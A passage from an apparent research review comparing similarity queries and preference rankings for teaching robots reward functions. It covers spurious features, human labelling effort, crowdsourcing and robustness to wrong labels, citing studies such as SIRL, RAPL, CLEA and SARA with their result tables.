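Tien and colleagues traced similar failures to particular features. The arm in their reaching task was supposed to bring its tip to a target, but it folded up and spun instead. In the training data, faster movement went with slightly higher reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. The robot then spun much faster than in any training trajectory, so even this small weight produced a large reward. The learned reward was 45.0 for the spinning robot and 3.4 for a successful one, while the true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6.

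Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, improved the reaching robot almost in proportion to the number removed. It did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth. The robot needs that feature, but the network had learned to use it incorrectly. An encoder can therefore drop everything irrelevant and still lead to a bad reward.

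A missing feature can be equally damaging. When the reward network's input didn't include the food on the spoon, the network learned to reward bringing the spoon to the mouth whether or not the food stayed on it, and the robot fed the patient only 4% of the time. With the true reward, the robot succeeded 99% of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either. A camera with a blocked view could cause the same problem, and choosing different questions wouldn't fix it.

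In a third task, the robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The learned reward predicted 92.8% of held-out preferences, but the robot trained on it succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 97% when trained on the true reward. Neither more preferences nor a larger network solved the problem. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added a measurement of whether a proper scratch had taken place. That result supports teaching the features before the reward, as SIRL and RAPL try to do.

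These failures appear when maximising a learned reward leads a robot into situations the training data did not cover. RAPL's reward may reduce the risk by drawing the robot towards expert behaviour. But staying close to familiar behaviour does not always prevent these failures. When Tien and colleagues added a penalty for straying from the training data, the robot learned to exploit the penalty too, and performance got worse.

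In 2026, Hwang and colleagues tested the same weakness with images instead of lists of measurements. Each scene contained a large and a small cube, one red and one blue, and the simulated user always preferred the trajectory that handled the larger cube. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and blue in the pushing and placing tasks. The test swapped these colours. The table shows how often each learned reward picked the right trajectory, where guessing would give 50%.

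| Task | Original colours | Swapped colours | Swapped, one reward for all four tasks | Swapped, all four tasks and stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 83% | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 100% | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 98% | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 100% | 5% | 59% | 98% |

Accuracy far below 50%, as in picking up and pulling, means the network was following colour instead of size. The problem was worse with images than with exact measurements of the same tasks. When the networks received the measurements, accuracy after the swap was 54% for picking up, 99% for pushing, 83% for placing and 87% for pulling.

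Training on all four tasks together helped because red marked the larger cube in two of them and the smaller cube in the other two, so colour no longer predicted every answer. Preferences can correct reliance on a spurious feature if the scenes vary enough. Adding more preferences alone helped much less. In a version with two tasks, raising the number of preferences per task from 200 to 2,000 only slightly improved the methods without Hwang and colleagues' correction.

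That correction adds a short reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the embedding space. Training then splits each trajectory's embedding into a part along that direction and a remainder, and requires the first part to explain the preference. The reasons were simulated, and real users may give vague or mistaken ones.

Hwang and colleagues also made background colour predict which trajectory was preferred. In one pushing task, preferred trajectories had a blue background and the others a grey one, while a second pushing task reversed the colours. After the colours were swapped, rewards learned from preferences alone were right 23% of the time in the first task and 11% in the second. A version of their method that also used reasons for the preferences reached 79% and 90%.

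Similarity queries would not have avoided the cube problem. Suppose a user sees two videos of the robot handling the large red cube and one of it handling the small blue cube. The user pairs the first two because of size, but an encoder that represents only colour would pair them too. As long as size and colour never vary separately, an encoder can fit both similarity answers and rankings using either feature. The designer has to include large blue cubes and small red ones.

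RAPL's clutter task is a weaker test of whether an encoder relies on spurious features than Hwang and colleagues' colour swap, because Tian and colleagues did not change which objects had which colour after training. The encoder had to cope with irrelevant colours, but it may have learned shape, or some combination of shape and colour that would fail after a swap.

### Later work and the missing comparison

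In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used optimal transport without training the encoder. They started with ten pairwise preferences and many unjudged clips, and took embeddings from a frozen network trained on videos of everyday human activities. If one unjudged clip resembled the preferred clips and another resembled the rejected ones, the method inferred that the user would prefer the first.

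Luu and colleagues then trained the reward on the inferred preferences. Across four simulated manipulation tasks, success averaged 68%, compared with 31% when the reward was trained on the ten preferences alone and 71% with the true reward. In two of the tasks, they also changed the lighting, textures and backgrounds of the unjudged clips. Average success stayed between 74% and 82%, compared with 78% without the changes.

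These results seem to conflict with Tian and colleagues' finding that frozen encoders fail, but the two studies used different tasks. Luu and colleagues' robots had to do things like open a door, where most people would agree on what counts as success, while Tian and colleagues' simulated user wanted the objects moved in a particular way. A frozen encoder may capture the first kind of goal and miss the second. Luu and colleagues' reward network also received exact states, so changes to the images could affect only the inferred preferences. They did not compare their method with RAPL.

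*Robometer* (2026) presents a reward model for many robots and tasks, trained on comparisons between trajectories. It compares whole videos, whereas an earlier method in its tests compares only the final frames. Final frames can't show whether two objects travelled together or one at a time, so they would be useless for the grouping preference. Like RAPL, *Robometer* learns from which trajectory is better, not from which trajectories are alike.

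Searches of the preprint server arXiv for 2025 and 2026 found no study that trained the same image encoder on both similarity queries and preference rankings, though they could have missed a study published only elsewhere. The closest study, by Dennler and colleagues, trained encoders for videos, sounds and head movements on triplets from the behaviours that 25 people chose to explore. It used rankings by 42 other people only to test the encoders, and nobody answered a similarity query. The videos were animations for the robot's screen, not camera images of a robot at work.

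A direct comparison could reuse most of the existing setup. A simulated user could answer both questions about the same 150 sets of three videos, and each set of answers could be used to train the last layer of ResNet-18. The distance measure, the ten demonstrations and the training of the robot would stay the same. The tests would cover the original task, new tasks that weight the same features differently, and scenes with swapped colours.

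The example with D, E and F suggests that rankings would do better on the original task and similarity queries on the new ones. To avoid the advantage built into SIRL's simulations, the researchers would also have to vary which features the simulated user considers when judging similarity.

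## Studies with people: time, effort and what was learned

A simulated teacher needs no time or effort to answer, so simulations can't show how long people take to answer these questions or whether they will put up with hundreds of them. Studies with people provide some of this information, but most tested only one kind of question, so comparing similarity queries with rankings means combining results from different robots, tasks and baselines.

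### Ten people and a thousand similarity answers

Bobu and colleagues tested SIRL with ten people from their campus, aged 20 to 28, most of whom had technical backgrounds. They used the simulated JacoRobot arm but removed the human figure from the scene and kept only two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Participants could replay each trajectory, rotate the view and see the arm's path drawn as a line.

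The researchers first explained the two features and gave examples of preferences a person might have, without assigning one. Each participant then practised and answered 100 similarity queries. Next, each participant received a scenario and answered 100 preference queries to match it. In one scenario, smoke in the kitchen meant that the arm should stay high above the table.

Bobu and colleagues trained one SIRL encoder on all 1,000 similarity answers and compared it with a random, untrained encoder. The SIRL encoder halved the feature prediction error (p < 0.0001). They then trained a reward network for each participant on 70 of that person's preferences, tested it on the other 30, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The SIRL encoder gave more accurate predictions in all three versions of this test. The last column of the table, calculated from the F statistics, shows how much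 of the variation in accuracy the choice of encoder explains.

| Preferences predicted | Source of the similarity answers | F(1, 18) | p | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' own | All ten participants | 6.02 | 0.025 | 25% |
| Participants' own | The other nine participants | 4.75 | 0.043 | 21% |
| Simulated, for ten rewards | All ten participants | 16.11 | < 0.001 | 47% |

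A p-value of 0.025 means that if the two encoders were equally good, about 2.5% of such studies would show a difference at least this large. The benefit was clearest with simulated preferences, probably because mistakes in participants' own preference answers hid part of it.

The second row matters most for reuse. An encoder trained on nine people's answers worked almost as well for the tenth person as one also trained on that person's answers. But all ten had heard the same explanation of the same two features, and Bobu and colleagues concede that they had almost "engineered" how participants saw the task. The study therefore shows that people can apply given features consistently enough to train an encoder, but not that similarity queries can uncover features the designer didn't know about.

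The comparison also does not show that similarity queries are a better use of people's time than preferences. The SIRL encoder benefited from 1,000 extra answers that the random encoder did not have. A fairer comparison would have given the method with the random encoder 100 more preferences from each participant.

Some participants said the flat screen was misleading, because their judgement of which trajectories were alike changed with the viewpoint. Others struggled to weigh height against distance from the laptop. A better display could fix the first problem, but the second comes from the question itself, which doesn't specify how much each feature should count. SIRL did slightly better for the six participants whose scenarios involved both features. Bobu and colleagues think the encoder may have mixed the two features, which would make it less useful to someone who cares about only one.

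### Twenty rankings on a real robot

Tian and colleagues tested RAPL on a real Franka arm, using tasks the robot could complete in ways the user disliked. The user wanted the robot to lift a cup by the handle without touching the inside, to hold a bag of crisps by its edges, and to pick up a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl.

For each task, the researchers trained a controller on 100 demonstrations that included several ways of doing it. They recorded the robot at work and asked the user for 20 preference rankings of the videos. RAPL learned a reward from these rankings and used it to produce 200 more rankings automatically. The researchers then fine-tuned the controller on the automatic rankings, which made it more likely to choose movements that the reward favoured.

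In the test, the robot attempted each task in 15 random arrangements, and the user graded each attempt as good or bad. The table shows the share graded good. For the last column, people labelled 100 rankings by hand for the fine-tuning, so no learned reward was involved.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | RAPL, 20 rankings | Direct reward prediction, same 20 | Direct reward prediction, 60 | 100 rankings by hand |
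|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Crisps | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A score from fifteen attempts is only a rough estimate. The standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/15), which is 0.10 for a score of 0.8 and 0.13 for a score of 0.5. With 95% margins, RAPL's lead over direct reward prediction on the same 20 rankings is 0.5 ± 0.31 for the cup, 0.4 ± 0.30 for the fork and 0.3 ± 0.34 for the crisps. The lead for the crisps could be luck, but the average lead over the three tasks, 0.40 ± 0.18, is very unlikely to be luck. Direct reward prediction with 20 rankings averaged 0.27, the same as the robot before fine-tuning.

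The evidence that RAPL saves human effort is weaker. Its average lead over direct reward prediction with 60 rankings is 0.17 ± 0.19, so the two may be equally good. RAPL's average of 0.67 equals the average for 100 rankings labelled by hand, but that comparison also has a margin of ± 0.19.

These margins allow for chance in the 15 arrangements, but not for chance in which videos the user ranked or for differences between users. Tian and colleagues describe a single "end-user" who both ranked the videos and graded the results, and they don't report how many people took part.

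### Where a day of ranking goes

Tian and colleagues estimate that 200 rankings take about a day, but they don't separate the robot's time from the person's. An eight-hour day would allow 144 seconds for each ranking. In a study described below, people took an average of 27 seconds to choose a favourite from three robot behaviours, and at that pace 200 answers would take an hour and a half. Putting three videos in full order takes longer, but even at a minute per ranking, the person would spend less than half the day judging.

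Most of the day therefore probably goes to running the robot and putting the objects back. If every ranking used three new videos, the robot would make 600 recordings. An hour and a half of judging would leave enough of the day for 39 seconds per recording, which is plausible for lifting a cup and resetting the table. If the rankings shared videos, the robot would need fewer runs.

Similarity queries also need recordings, so using them instead of rankings would not save robot time. But once the recordings exist, people can answer either kind of question without using the robot again. Judging RAPL's 20 rankings at 27 seconds each would take nine minutes.

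### Learning from what people choose to try

Dennler and colleagues developed contrastive learning from exploratory actions (CLEA) to teach features without asking separate questions. In their first study, 25 people each designed four signals for Kuri, a small wheeled home robot that was helping them find lost items. The signals showed, for example, that the robot was searching or had found the item. For each signal, participants picked one of 5,192 videos to play on the robot's screen, one of 867 sounds and one of 2,125 head movements.

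Participants could search in two ways. In one, they picked a favourite from three options. In the other, they could scroll through and filter a list of up to 100 options and try them out on the robot. On average, each person picked 15 favourites, at 27 seconds each, and tried out 73 behaviours from the longer lists, at 9 seconds each, including the time spent looking through the list.

These times show that browsing is quicker per action than choosing a favourite, and that people will do a lot of it when it helps them reach their own goal. They can't be used to compare CLEA with similarity queries, because the 27-second question asked for a preference.

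Browsing also produces many triplets. If someone tries 4 of 100 behaviours, their choices yield 576 triplets with two tried behaviours and one ignored, and 18,240 with two ignored and one tried. But these triplets are weak evidence of similarity, because a person may try two behaviours for unrelated reasons or ignore two that have nothing in common. CLEA relies on these coincidences averaging out over many people.

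To test the features, Dennler and colleagues asked 42 new participants to each complete ten rankings of five behaviours. They compared three encoders trained with CLEA against four without it. Two of the CLEA encoders also learned to reconstruct the behaviours, one as a plain autoencoder and one as a variational autoencoder. The four encoders without CLEA were a plain autoencoder, a variational autoencoder, a large pre-trained network and a random network.

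CLEA combined with the plain autoencoder best predicted how new participants ranked videos and sounds. For head movements, it tied with CLEA alone and with the random network. Dennler and colleagues also measured how quickly a weighted sum of each encoder's features came to match a participant's taste, using three media and five embedding sizes. An encoder trained with CLEA did best in 13 of these 15 tests, whereas by chance one of the three CLEA-trained encoders would have come first in about six.

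CLEA did much worse without reconstruction, beating both autoencoders in only 5 of the 15 tests. For sounds with eight-number embeddings, it scored 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.23 for the variational autoencoder and 0.44 for the two combined. Data on what people chose to try seems to work best when used to correct features learned from the behaviours themselves.

Dennler and colleagues object to similarity queries because users may have little motivation to answer them, whereas CLEA gets its data from something users already want to do.

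The argument depends on the robot's owner having to answer the queries. Bobu and colleagues instead propose crowdsourcing them to many people, who may be paid. A designer can then reuse the answers for other users and tasks. CLEA supports this reply, since features learned from 25 people helped predict the preferences of 42 others.

CLEA also depends on behaviours that people can take in at a glance. Dennler and colleagues used a video frame, a picture of the sound or a graph of the robot's joint angles to show each behaviour. A single frame of an arm carrying coffee doesn't show how close the mug later comes to a laptop. Owners who already know what their robot can do may have little reason to explore.

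### Making rankings easier to give

How much effort a ranking takes also depends on which trajectories the robot shows. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them:

- **Information gain** picks trajectories whose ranking should reveal the most about the weights in the user's reward function. They are easy to tell apart, but they don't get better as the robot learns, so the user may see no progress.
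- **CMA-ES**, a general-purpose search method, picks trajectories close to those the user has already ranked highly. They improve over time but can look almost identical.
- **CMA-ES-IG** generates a larger batch in the same way as CMA-ES, sorts it into groups of similar trajectories and shows the one at the centre of each group.

Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 used all three methods. They taught a JACO arm to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and taught Blossom, a small tabletop robot, to gesture happiness, sadness or anger. The researchers had them rank only three trajectories at a time because working memory is limited. People in a pilot study had wanted to look back at earlier trajectories, so the researchers added a box for saving a favourite.

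| Method | Robot seemed to adapt (0–8) | Ease of use (0–8) | Overall preference (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

Participants found CMA-ES-IG significantly easier to use than CMA-ES (p = 0.016), but not significantly easier than information gain. They preferred it overall to both (p = 0.022 and p = 0.009). Distinct trajectories apparently make ranking easier, but people also want to see the robot improve. Waiting time also matters, and in simulation with 32 features, information gain took 6.3 seconds to compute each question, while CMA-ES-IG took 5 milliseconds.

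The study didn't include similarity queries, and its rankings set weights on features that an autoencoder had already learned. But its results suggest a problem for similarity queries. Users can't see the robot improve while answering them, because the answers don't show which behaviour is good. Distinct trajectories could make similarity queries easier too. SIRL drew the trajectories for its queries at random, so some trios may have been needlessly hard.

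### Asking for the reason as well

Another way to learn more from each preference is to ask which features caused it. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* with pictures of mushrooms that differed in six features, such as colour, smell and weight. They recruited 36 people online, divided them into three groups of 12, and asked each person 30 questions. All the groups chose the better of two mushrooms. Two of the groups also said which mushroom was better on each feature, and one of those groups also described which features had mattered.

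The method assumes that any feature the person leaves out is irrelevant. Suppose someone prefers mushroom A to mushroom B and mentions only colour and shape. The preference should still hold if the mushrooms swap weights, smells or other unmentioned features. With four unmentioned features, there are 15 sets of swaps, so one answer produces up to 15 extra training examples. The same reasoning could separate the laptop's position from the mug's distance to it, if the user mentioned only the distance.

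Rewards learned from the fullest answers were more accurate than those learned from simple preferences, especially when few features mattered. The effect on effort was less clear. Compared with people who gave only preferences, those who judged every feature took longer (p = 0.03), found it harder to describe what they wanted (p = 0.02) and were more frustrated (p = 0.01). The group that also gave descriptions did not differ significantly from the preference-only group on any of these measures.

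Peng and colleagues conclude that explaining a choice comes naturally to people, which could be true, but their study doesn't establish that descriptions add no effort. The group giving descriptions answered everything the feature-only group did and then did more. This longer task seemed easier, but with 12 people in each group, chance differences between the groups could explain that.

Participants also received a scoring rule to apply, so they already knew which features mattered. A robot's owner would have to work that out, and the designer would need a list of features to connect to the owner's words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* tested a method that changes the list as people talk. In a one-hour session, participants watched a simulated arm follow a wrong path, shown next to the right one, and told the robot what to correct. The method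 learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence and kept performing well afterwards, while the comparison methods got worse as they collected spurious features.

### Faster ways to collect triplets

Timings for similarity judgements come mainly from research on pictures. Demiralp, Bernstein and Heer (2014), in *Learning Perceptual Kernels for Visualization Design*, asked 600 online workers to compare the shapes, colours and sizes used in charts. The study tested five formats for these comparisons, each with sets of 10 or 16 items.

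| Task | Seconds per answer, 10 items | Total for 10 items | Total for 16 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which of two items is more like a reference | 2.5 | 5.8 min | 23.4 min |
| Pick the odd one out of three | 3.2 | 7.3 min | 23.5 min |
| Rate a pair on a 5-point scale | 3.3 | 3.0 min | 7.4 min |
| Rate a pair on a 9-point scale | 3.6 | 3.3 min | 8.1 min |
| Arrange all the items on a page | – | 0.7 min | 3.0 min |

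Triplets with a reference took the least time per answer, but both triplet formats took longer than ratings overall because there are more triplets than pairs. Arranging all the items on a page was by far the fastest, but it gave the poorest results. A page has only two dimensions, so it can't fully represent items that differ in more than two ways.

Demiralp and colleagues found that answers in the reference format were the most consistent from person to person, and that the results changed least when some participants were removed. They recommend this format when time and money allow. This is relevant to SIRL, which uses the odd-one-out format. With symbols that varied in both shape and colour, odd-one-out answers produced a map grouped entirely by shape, while maps from the other formats also reflected colour.

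Demiralp and colleagues explain the difference by noting that an odd-one-out answer doesn't show which of the two paired items is closer to the third. If A and B are 0.1 apart, and C is 0.8 from A and 0.9 from B, only a question with C as the reference shows that A is closer to C than B is. In the same way, a large difference in a robot arm's height could hide a smaller difference in its distance from the laptop, so roboticists may learn more by naming one trajectory as the reference.

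A single question can also yield several triplets. Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014), in *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, showed online workers a reference photograph of food beside a grid of others and asked which ones would taste most similar. Choosing k photographs from a grid of n produces k(n − k) triplets, because each chosen photograph is judged closer to the reference than each of the rest.

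| Grid | Triplets per screen | Seconds per screen | Seconds per triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose 1 of 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Choose 2 of 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Choose 4 of 8 | 16 | 7.7 | 0.5 |
| Choose 4 of 16 | 48 | 9.6 | 0.2 |

Each triplet from a grid was less informative than a randomly chosen one, because some photographs appeared in the answers far more often than others. The larger number of triplets more than made up for this. A map that cost $0.75 to make with the largest grid would have cost about $5.00 with single triplets. Wilber and colleagues used their finished map to estimate the second figure, since collecting enough single triplets from people would have been too expensive. Part of the saving came from lower pay, as workers earned a median of $3.76 an hour on the largest grid and about $10 on the smallest.

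Grids would save less time with robot videos, because people can scan 16 photographs in seconds but have to watch each movement. If clips last nine seconds, like the handovers in the CMA-ES-IG study, watching a reference and 16 others takes two and a half minutes. That is 3.2 seconds per triplet, compared with 27 seconds if triplets are shown one at a time, but few people would remember 17 clips well enough to compare them. A reference and four clips would take 45 seconds and produce up to four triplets, or about 11 seconds each. Drawing each path as a line, as Bobu and colleagues did, might allow larger grids.

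Designers can also ask fewer questions by choosing comparisons in stages. *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025) collected similarity judgements on 2,098 images. After building a rough map, it compared each image mainly with its 36 nearest neighbours, about 1.7% of all possible pairs. It also showed the same groups of images at four different relative rotations to measure how much rotation affected the answers. A robot study could show the same trajectories from several camera angles to address the viewpoint problem SIRL's participants reported.

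### One answer and many tasks

A similarity query and a ranking of three trajectories both show a person three clips, so one answer takes about the same time in either format. With nine-second clips and three seconds to decide, that is about 30 seconds. The total effort depends on how many answers are needed and who can give them.

At that rate, RAPL's 20 rankings would take ten minutes, and SIRL's 1,000 similarity answers would take more than eight hours, enough time to rank trajectories for 50 tasks. For an owner working alone, similarity queries make sense only if the robot will learn a great many tasks.

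Sharing the work changes this comparison, because ten people could give the 1,000 answers in 50 minutes each. At the $16 an hour that Peng and colleagues paid, the total would be about $133, or 13 cents per robot if 1,000 robots used the encoder. Strangers can judge whether two movements are alike, but rankings are harder to share because they depend on the owner's current preferences, which a stranger can't know.

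Even if owners get the encoder without any effort, they still have to give preferences for each task. Bobu and colleagues trained each participant's reward on 70 pairwise preferences, which at 21 seconds each would take about 25 minutes. That is longer than RAPL's 20 rankings would take, although RAPL also used 100 demonstrations per task to train the robot's controller. SIRL's study measured success by how well a reward predicted choices, while RAPL's measured it by what a robot did. To show that similarity queries save owners time, researchers would have to find out how few preferences people can give with a shared encoder before the robot's behaviour gets worse.

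Crowdsourcing works best for features that most people notice, such as a mug's height or its distance from a laptop. Crowd workers don't know which mug is the owner's favourite, so the owner would have to teach the robot that feature.

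## What happens when answers are inconsistent

People who answer dozens of questions about robot videos will sometimes contradict themselves or one another. How much harm this does depends on why the answers conflict and how training uses them.

### Four causes of inconsistent answers

- Slips: the user knows the answer but presses the wrong button, or has forgotten the first clip by the end of the third.
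- Near-ties: two options are almost equally good, or almost equally alike, so the user is close to guessing.
- A changed criterion: the user judges one question by height and the next by distance from the laptop.
- Disagreement between people: each person is consistent, but they weight the features differently.

Researchers reproduce these causes in different ways. *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics* (2019) flips correct triplet answers with a fixed probability, which resembles slips. *Landmark Ordinal Embedding* imitates near-ties with a distance-based answer model. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* changes the criterion on purpose by telling people to compare trios of objects by appearance, by concept or by context. One person could correctly answer the same trio differently under each instruction.

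Wrong answers are common enough to matter. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites estimates that 5% to 38% of preference labels are wrong, and studies in which labellers disagreed roughly 25% of the time.

Correct answers can also look inconsistent when the embedding has too few dimensions. *Low-dimensional Data Embedding via Robust Ranking* (Amid, Vlassis and Warmuth, 2016) gives the example of points spread around a circle. No arrangement of these points along a line satisfies every true triplet.

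### What repeated and overlapping questions reveal

| Cause | Same question asked again | Overlapping questions to one person |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Answers often differ | Some contradictions |
| Near-tie | Answers often differ | Some contradictions |
| Changed criterion | Answers may well agree | Contradictions between questions |
| Disagreement between people | Each person repeats their own answer | No contradictions |

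Overlapping preferences can form a cycle, in which the user prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and each answer has an 80% chance of being correct. At least one of the three answers will be wrong 49% of the time, but they will form a cycle only 16% of the time. About two-thirds of the sets of answers that contain an error will therefore look consistent.

Some cycles involve no mistakes. Suppose three trajectories pass 50, 60 and 70 cm from the laptop, and the closer ones carry the mug lower. A user who prefers the mug lower and ignores 10 cm differences in distance from the laptop will choose 50 cm over 60 cm, and 60 cm over 70 cm. The same user may still choose 70 cm over 50 cm, because a 20 cm difference can matter more to them than the mug's height. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this cycle because it gives each trajectory a single score.

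A single ranking of three trajectories can't contain a cycle, so the designer has to look for contradictions between rankings that share trajectories. Pooling rankings can create a cycle. For example, if three people rank the trajectories A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

An odd-one-out answer can't contradict itself either. But if the designer asks three questions about the same trio, each with a different trajectory as the reference, the user might say that B is nearest to A, C is nearest to B and A is nearest to C. No three distances can satisfy all three answers, so naming a reference lets the designer check for contradictions. Demiralp and colleagues also found greater consistency with this format.

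Repeating questions can reveal inconsistent answers in any query format. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* collected four judgements on each of 1,218 triplets and swapped the order of the two options in half of them. Swapping the order shows whether people favour one side of the screen. With robot videos, it could also show whether people forget the clip they saw first.

### How one wrong answer affects training

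In direct reward prediction, a wrong preference pushes the two scores in the wrong direction. Rajaram and colleagues give the ratio of this push to the push from a correct answer, which works out to exp(g), where g is the current gap between the scores. A wrong answer pushes about 20 times as hard as a correct one when the gap is three points, but only 1.1 times as hard when the gap is 0.1. Wrong answers are therefore much more harmful on easy questions than on near-ties.

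More data limits the damage from random slips. If a user gets the same comparison wrong 10% of the time, training settles on a gap of 2.2 points between the two options, at which the model also predicts 10% wrong answers. The slips shrink the gap but don't reverse the order. With only a few answers, there may be no correct ones to offset a slip.

A wrong odd-one-out answer changes both terms of SIRL's triplet loss. Suppose the encoder correctly places A at 0, B at 0.2 and C at 1.0 on a line, and the margin is 0.5. The squared distances are 0.04 between A and B, 0.64 between B and C, and 1.00 between A and C.

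| Pair chosen as most alike | Loss from the two terms | What the answer implies about distances |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (correct) | 0 + 0 = 0 | Two true comparisons |
| B and C | 1.10 + 0.14 = 1.24 | One false, one true |
| A and C | 1.46 + 0.86 = 2.32 | Two false comparisons |

The wrong answers move the embeddings, while the correct answer has no effect until the encoder comes close to violating it. Choosing the second-closest pair does less damage than choosing the most distant pair, and is the more likely mistake in a near-tie.

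Mistakes in rankings affect RAPL differently, because Tian and colleagues anchor each triplet on the top-ranked video. Swapping the lower two videos reverses the triplet, while swapping the upper two changes the anchor and may still produce a triplet that agrees with the scores. The table gives the probability of each ranking under the Plackett–Luce model and whether the triplet derived from it agrees with the scores. The middle column uses the scores from the coffee example, and the last column uses scores in which the top two nearly tie.

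| Ranking given | Derived triplet | Scores A 3.0, B 2.0, C 1.8 | Scores A 3.0, B 2.8, C 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (correct) | A is nearer to B than to C | 33%, true | 44%, true |
| A, C, B | A is nearer to C than to B | 27%, false | 7%, false |
| B, A, C | B is nearer to A than to C | 17%, false | 37%, true |
| B, C, A | B is nearer to C than to A | 5%, true | 5%, false |
| C, A, B | C is nearer to A than to B | 13%, false | 4%, false |
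| C, B, A | C is nearer to B than to A | 5%, true | 3%, true |

In the coffee example, the derived triplet is true only 43% of the time. When the top two videos are nearly tied, it is true 84% of the time, although the user gets the whole ranking right only 44% of the time. A designer using RAPL could look for trios with two good videos and one clearly worse one. Direct reward prediction would use all three pairwise preferences in each ranking, and swapping two adjacent videos makes only one of those preferences wrong.

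### The price of asking again

The designer can remove some slips by asking each question three times and taking the majority answer. If each answer is correct 80% of the time and mistakes are independent, the majority is correct for a pair with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Suppose an odd-one-out question has two wrong answers, each with a 10% chance of being chosen. At least two of the three responses are correct 89.6% of the time, as before. All three differ 4.8% of the time, and picking one at random is correct in a third of those cases, which raises the accuracy to 91.2%.

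Both versions triple the number of questions. At 30 seconds each, SIRL's 1,000 similarity answers would take 25 hours instead of just over eight, and RAPL's 20 rankings would take half an hour instead of ten minutes. The designer can get the same accuracy with fewer questions by asking a third time only when the first two answers differ. This takes an average of 2.32 questions per pair, or 2.34 per odd-one-out trio.

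Asking new questions usually provides more information than repeating old ones. If all possible answers are equally likely beforehand and the user is right 80% of the time, three different pairwise questions provide 0.83 bits in total, while the majority answer from asking one question three times provides 0.52. For odd-one-out questions, the figures are 1.99 and 1.07 bits. Repetition makes sense mainly when the training method handles wrong answers badly, or when the designer wants to measure how reliable a user is.

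Repeating a query also helps little when the options are nearly tied. If each answer is only 55% likely to be correct, the majority of three answers is correct 57% of the time. Repetition doesn't resolve stable disagreements between people, because the majority answer depends on which group is larger in the sample.

### SARA and wrong preference labels

Rajaram and colleagues designed SARA (Similarity as Reward Alignment) to tolerate wrong preference labels. Despite its name, it doesn't ask people about similarity. It works in four steps:

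1. Split the judged pairs into a set of preferred trajectories and a set of rejected ones, and put both members of a tied pair in both sets.
2. Compute an embedding for each trajectory, divide each set into random halves, and combine each half into one summary embedding.
3. Train the network to pull the two preferred summaries together, pull the two rejected summaries together, and push the preferred and rejected summaries apart. Draw new halves in each round.
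4. Freeze the network and reward the robot for behaviour whose embedding is close to a summary of all the preferred trajectories.

A mislabelled trajectory has limited influence in SARA because it is only one member of a large set. But SARA discards the information about which trajectory beat which, so a mediocre trajectory that beat a terrible one counts as preferred.

Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on human-labelled sets of 100 to 500 pairs and randomly flipped up to 40% of the labels that weren't ties. The original labels may have contained mistakes, so "0%" in the table means only that the researchers flipped no labels. The tasks involved a simulated hopping robot, a two-legged walker and a robot arm in a kitchen.

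The SARA paper compares its method with three others. Preference Transformer (PT) learns a reward from the Bradley–Terry model, and a filtered version of PT drops the worst-fitting answers, up to 30% of the total. Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO) trains the robot's controller without an explicit reward. The table shows normalised returns averaged over the six tasks in the paper's main results, where higher is better.

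| Labels flipped | SARA | PT | PT with filtering | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.8 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 |
| 10% | 78.0 | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 |
| 20% | 77.7 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 |
| 40% | 70.7 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 |

SARA and the unfiltered PT scored almost the same with up to 10% of labels flipped, but at 20% SARA was more than ten points ahead. Training with the true reward gave an average of 76.2. SARA's learned rewards also matched the true rewards better. In one walking task with 40% of labels flipped, the correlation with the true reward was 0.51 for SARA, −0.14 for PT and −0.09 for filtered PT.

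Results for individual tasks varied a lot by chance. DPPO's return on one hopping task fell from 108 to 29 at 20% flipped labels, then rose to 55 at 40%, an increase that the extra wrong labels can't explain. Across 24 combinations of task and error rate, SARA's lead over each of the other methods was statistically significant (p < 0.01). But the 24 results aren't independent, because they come from only six tasks, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

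The summaries seem to matter. Rajaram and colleagues also tried a version that compared individual trajectories and then learned a Bradley–Terry reward. With 20% of labels flipped, this version had a return of 64 on one hopping task, compared with 83 for the version with summaries, and 57 compared with 76 on one walking task. On the two tasks with many expert trajectories, the versions performed about equally well.

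RAPL also rewards closeness to good behaviour, so it may be similarly tolerant of inconsistent answers. Tian and colleagues did not test this, because their simulated user always ranked videos by the true reward. SARA's tests used pairwise preferences and lists of measurements, so they don't show how wrong rankings would affect a visual encoder.

### Wrong answers in triplet training

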